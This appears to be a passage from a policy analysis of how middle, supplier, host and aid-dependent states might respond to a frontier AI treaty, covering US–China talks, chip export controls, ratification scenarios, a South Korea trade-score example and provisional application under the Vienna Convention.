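Control over chips may also become less useful over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. Scher and colleagues share this worry, and cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a task that needs 16 H100s today would need about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single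 chips, and a state outside the treaty would lose little if members refused to sell it large quantities.

This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and check where they work. They admit that a small group using ordinary computers might escape notice. They also acknowledge that the agreement could help governments abuse their power, because it involves tracking researchers and centralising computing. They argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more, but a legislature asked to approve the treaty might give more weight to the surveillance it would have to authorise at home.

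Provisions on the use of force could also discourage ratification. *Article XII* in an earlier version of the MIRI text treats pre-emptive action against dangerous AI projects as something the United Nations Charter's right to self-defence may justify. The middle-power proposal would let members claim the same right in extreme cases. The Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject a broader reading. A small state might want protection from another country's AI project but hesitate to endorse a rule that a stronger state could later use to justify attacking it.

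## Which middle and dependent states would ratify a frontier AI treaty

A state's response to a frontier AI treaty would depend heavily on whether the United States, China, both or neither supported it. It would also depend on what the state had at stake. Suppliers, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, sell chips or the equipment to make them. Hosts, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, have large data centres or plan to build them. Protected allies, such as Canada and Australia, rely on the United States for their defence. Small aid-dependent states, such as Palau and Laos, have almost no AI industry and few treaty lawyers. These groups overlap; South Korea, for example, is both a supplier and a protected ally. No government has faced this choice yet, so any forecast is an inference from other treaties.

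### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither has proposed binding limits on frontier development. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

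The US-China channel for AI incidents still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expects them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

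Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

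The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). By early December neither appeared to have announced a result. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after the summit he also said he and Xi both wanted "reasonable regulations". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

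The present situation is therefore closest to the case where neither power supports a treaty. It could change with a new government, as Australia's position on the Kyoto Protocol did.

### Dependence on AI supply

A state can depend on others for AI chips, the export licences needed to buy them, cloud services and AI models. The United States controls much of this supply, and has used its control over chip licences the most.

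In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. A year later it tightened the rules for other host countries to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have needed a licence, with an exemption for companies based in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore keep expanding without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs.

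Licences are well suited to continuing pressure, because a government that receives chips in yearly batches always has the next batch to lose.

Cutting off cloud services would work faster than banning sales of new chips. If a country replaces a quarter of its chips each year, a ban would remove only a quarter of its computing power in the first year, but a country that rented all its computing from abroad could lose it in a day. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court. India had not joined the sanctions, so the case shows that a state can be exposed to another power's decisions through a private company.

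Access to models can also depend on politics. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever the companies operated. Openly released models, many of them Chinese, limit the harm such decisions can do.

China's leverage comes mainly from materials and manufacturing. In late 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the company from its Chinese owner. Some carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks. China has also restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers use. In November 2026 it extended a suspension of several of these controls for the United States, but it was unclear whether Japan would get similar relief on rare earths, according to BOL News' *China extends key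 mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. So an ally of the United States may be more exposed to Chinese retaliation than the United States itself.

These measures show that a great power could impose a large loss *L*. None of them was meant to make a state join or reject a treaty, so they don't show the probability *p* that a great power would impose such a loss over ratification.

### Likely responses

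The table gives the most likely response of each kind of state. It separates the case where only the United States backs the treaty from the case where only China does, because the two powers have different kinds of leverage.

| | Both support it | Only the United States | Only China | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** | Ratifies after bargaining | Probably ratifies, but wants protection from Chinese retaliation | Stays out | Waits |
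| **Data-centre host** | Ratifies early | Accepts conditions on chips but may delay ratifying | Delays | Stays out |
| **Protected ally** | Ratifies | Ratifies | Stays out | Mostly waits |
| **Small aid-dependent state** | Ratifies once it has legal help | Follows its main donor | Follows its main donor | May ratify if it gives up little |

### If both powers support the treaty

A dependent state would have little reason to stay out if its protector, its main customers and its suppliers all wanted it to join. The main obstacles would be the cost of membership, resentment of the terms and slow domestic procedures.

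Suppliers would have the most to lose, because a treaty that limits training also limits chip sales. Suppose a supplier earns 10 a year from these sales and the treaty would cut this to 6. If the supplier stays out, the United States and China stop trading chips with it, and its income falls to 1. It is better off joining, but it can ask for compensation if the treaty cannot work without it. The great powers may refuse, because they know that staying out would cost the supplier 9 and joining only 4. The supplier therefore has leverage only if the great powers would struggle to replace it, or if its legislature might reject the treaty anyway.

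Countries that host data centres could gain from joining the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, non-members could still rent computing power in members' inspected data centres. A country such as Malaysia could sell them that service only if it joined. But it would have to accept inspectors who could see what its customers were doing, which might drive some of them away.

Protected allies would probably ratify too, although many would dislike a council on which only the United States and China had votes. Allies with their own AI companies, such as Canada, would have the most reason to object. Milewicz and Snidal's results suggest that powerful and independent states, such as India, would ratify more slowly than the allies if they could not change the text.

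A small state might have no computing cluster large enough to declare, but it would still need a law and an agency to enforce the ban on research. A model law and temporary help from a few lawyers might therefore speed up its ratification more than a large payment would.

The US Senate might reject a treaty that the president supported, so allies and suppliers would have a reason to sign early but ratify only after the Senate vote, as Mexico did with the Montreal Protocol.

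### If only one power supports it

The United States is unlikely to halt its own frontier development while China continues. A treaty it backed without China would more likely resemble the certification scheme, or an agreement among suppliers to keep chips from unregulated developers.

Suppliers already follow many American export rules, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to China after the new US restrictions of November 2026. But ratifying a treaty is harder to reverse than complying with an export rule, and is more openly a choice against China. A supplier would probably want help with minerals and lost sales before it ratified.

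Protected allies would have the strongest reasons to join an American treaty. Hosts would be more divided. They need American chips, but many also trade heavily with China, and they could satisfy Washington without joining by accepting conditions on individual shipments.

Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, has said that the United States is not forcing Indo-Pacific countries into an "existential choice" between it and China (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). He was discussing the military balance, and the chip rules suggest that the United States is less tolerant on AI. If both powers tolerate delay, most hosts will probably wait.

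A treaty backed only by China would attract different states. Many members of China's new AI organisation might join if the duties stayed light and the benefits were useful. Laos and Cambodia would be likely candidates. Hosts would find binding limits on frontier training harder to accept if the United States threatened to refuse them chips. China could not easily replace those chips if Bessent is right that its chipmakers are "many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. This leverage will shrink as Chinese chips improve.

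American allies would probably stay out of a Chinese treaty that the United States considered a danger to its security, as NATO members stayed out of the nuclear weapons ban. Canada and other allies joined the landmine ban and the International Criminal Court despite American opposition, but they did not think those treaties threatened the American protection they relied on. If an American government regarded leadership in AI as essential to its defence, it would treat a frontier AI treaty more like the nuclear ban.

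The EU's choice would matter most if the United States and China disagreed about the treaty. As with the Cartagena Protocol, the EU could offer market access and political support to states that ratified despite an opponent's objections.

### If neither power supports it

The treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons entered into force without the leading powers. The states that joined fastest usually had little to give up, and a frontier AI treaty would probably follow the same pattern. Pacific islands, Latin American states without frontier developers and some European states might ratify, particularly if campaigners made AI a public issue. A great power could pressure small states not to ratify, as happened at the International Maritime Organization, but it might not bother if their ratification changed nothing.

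Such a coalition's leverage would depend on the suppliers, which would also face the most pressure. The Netherlands could in principle stop selling and servicing the machines that advanced chipmakers need, but it would be confronting its main military ally and a large customer at the same time, and ASML's machines contain American parts. A Dutch government would probably need firm commitments from the rest of the EU first. Hosts would have almost no reason to join, since they would lose access to chips while frontier development continued in the United States and China.

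Protected allies would mostly wait, though some might act if they thought the race was more dangerous than angering the United States. They would have to fear advanced AI much more than most governments have shown they do. In the formula for pressure, *v* would have to include the expected harm from the race, multiplied by how much that state's own membership would reduce it. Most states' membership would reduce it only slightly, so even a government convinced of the danger might leave it to others to confront the United States.

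### South Korea's dependence network

South Korea exported goods worth about 710 billion dollars in 2025, according to its trade ministry. About 18 per cent went to China, 17 per cent to the United States and 10 per cent to the EU. These shares can serve as weights in a simple trade-network score.

Suppose that in every line-up the EU and any supporting power have ratified, but no other partner has yet. If only the United States supports the treaty, the score is 0.17 + 0.10 = 0.27. Counting China as an active opponent lowers it to 0.27 − 0.18 = 0.09.

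| Line-up | Score | Score if non-supporting powers count as −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both support it | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only the United States | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Only China | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −0.25 |

South Korea's trade score is almost the same for a treaty backed only by the United States as for one backed only by China, but its government would be unlikely to treat the two alike. The United States is South Korea's only formal ally, so the alliance score would be 1 for the US-backed treaty and 0 for the China-backed one. If trade and alliances counted equally, the combined scores would be about 0.64 and 0.14, but equal weights are arbitrary, and nobody has estimated the right ones for an AI treaty.

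Export shares also don't reflect which goods South Korea sells. Chips make up a large part of its exports to China, so a treaty restricting chip sales would affect that trade much more than a whaling treaty would.

Goodliffe and colleagues' estimate of how dependence networks affected ratification of the Rome Statute should not be applied to these scores. Neither the United States nor China ratified the statute during the years they studied, so their data cannot show how states respond when one of these two powers ratifies, which is the main difference between the line-ups here. The economic stakes of joining were also different. South Korea had no industry that depended on avoiding the International Criminal Court, but a frontier AI treaty could affect chips, its largest export. The underlying rate at which states would ratify a frontier AI treaty is also unknown.

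A trade score can be badly misleading, as South Korea's decision on the International Criminal Court shows. South Korea ratified in November 2002, when none of its three largest trading partners, the United States, Japan and China, had joined. It had belonged to the like-minded group at the Rome conference, so its own view of the Court probably mattered more than its trading partners' positions.

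### Whether middle states matter

One view is that only the United States and China matter. Frudd reports that after the Shenzhen summit, Trump suggested no other country was close to them in AI and added that "whoever wins SI wins". The MIRI draft also gives these two powers control at the start, but its purpose is to stop the race. An agreement between them to stop would remove most of the immediate danger, and no number of ratifications by states without frontier developers could make up for its absence.

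The other view is that suppliers and large markets can influence what the leading powers do. The Chinese economist John Gong argues that Europe lacks the capital, skilled workers and energy to lead in advanced AI but is still important in governing it, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Egyptian news site Elbalad (2026). The Netherlands and China supported multilateral rules on military AI and continued talks on export controls in a joint statement in November 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said export controls were for his country to decide, and opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

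Suppliers have so far used their position mostly in line with American policy. The Netherlands restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2023 after long talks with the United States. The United States needed Dutch help, which supports the view that suppliers matter, but the outcome was close to what Washington wanted. Suppliers would show independent leverage more clearly if one threatened to withhold something and the United States changed its policy in response, which has not happened so far in the Dutch dispute.

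The two sides are partly answering different questions, because middle states would have more influence over whether a treaty worked than over whether the leading powers proposed one. Middle states probably cannot stop frontier development if both leading powers want it to continue. But the United States and China could not easily enforce an agreement without the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, because a developer that moved abroad could still buy chips. Countries that could host such a developer matter for the same reason.

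Access to large markets is a weaker incentive to ratify. A company may follow European rules to keep its European customers, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will not give up superintelligence to protect sales. Market pressure could still help sway an undecided government whose companies want to keep their foreign revenue.

### Where past treaties may mislead

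Statistical studies of ratification usually give every state the same weight, which makes sense for explaining how governments behave. But only a few states have frontier developers, so a frontier AI treaty could have 150 members and control almost none of the development it was meant to limit. Hazard ratios estimated from all states would mainly reflect the behavior of states with little to give up.

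One state outside the treaty could also do far more harm than one state outside a pollution treaty. Suppose five states could each develop a dangerous system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it stays outside. With all five outside, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent.

If four states join, a 10 per cent risk remains. The first state to join reduces the risk by about 7 percentage points and the last by 10, whereas each member of the pollution treaty contributed the same amount. The last state to join could therefore demand a larger side payment than the first. The example assumes that the risks are independent, which may be wrong. A single remaining developer might take more care because it no longer had to race, or it might use its lead to threaten everyone else.

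A frontier AI treaty may not have a tipping point like the Montreal Protocol's, because a hundred members without advanced chips might put less pressure on a holdout than three members that supply them.

AI also changes much faster than governments ratify. Suppose a treaty took four years to enter into force, the average for recent environmental agreements. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by the estimated two-thirds a year, a model that had required 10²⁴ operations would by then need only

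10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²².

A hidden cluster of 16 H100 chips would need about two years to train that model when governments adopted the treaty, but about nine days by the time the treaty took effect. Negotiators could let a technical body lower the limits without a new ratification, but some legislatures would hesitate to approve limits that others could change later.

### Applying a treaty before it enters into force

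Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. A state can normally end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

Governments have provisionally applied arms control treaties before the treaties entered into force for them. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, applied provisionally from July 1992 until it entered into force that November. In 2013 Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally during the 30 days between its accession and the date it became a party, and inspectors were in the country before that period ended.

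A frontier AI treaty could use the same method for steps that are useful early and easy to reverse, such as registering chips, reporting large training runs and pausing exports to undeclared data centres. The method would be less suitable for handing over model code to foreign inspectors, because a state that later withdrew could not take the information back.

Not every state could apply the treaty provisionally. Brazil, Colombia, Guatemala and Peru all made reservations to Article 25, the provision on provisional application, when they joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In the United States, senators would probably object if a president applied a major treaty without their consent. The treaty could include a clause limiting provisional application to what each state's existing laws allow, but the obligations would then vary from state to state. A similar clause in the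 Energy Charter Treaty led to years of litigation over how far the treaty had bound Russia, which signed it but never ratified it.

Provisional application can also make ratification less urgent. Most of the trade agreement between Canada and the EU has applied provisionally since September 2017, and several EU members had still not ratified it years later. Their companies already had most of the benefits, so their parliaments lost little by waiting.

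Provisional application also brings back the risk to early joiners that a minimum participation rule removes. A supplier that paused its chip exports at once could lose customers to competitors that had not agreed to do the same. The treaty could avoid this by starting provisional application only after all of a named group of states had accepted it, including the main suppliers and the states with frontier developers. This could avoid waiting years for domestic approval, but it would let any state in the group delay the start.
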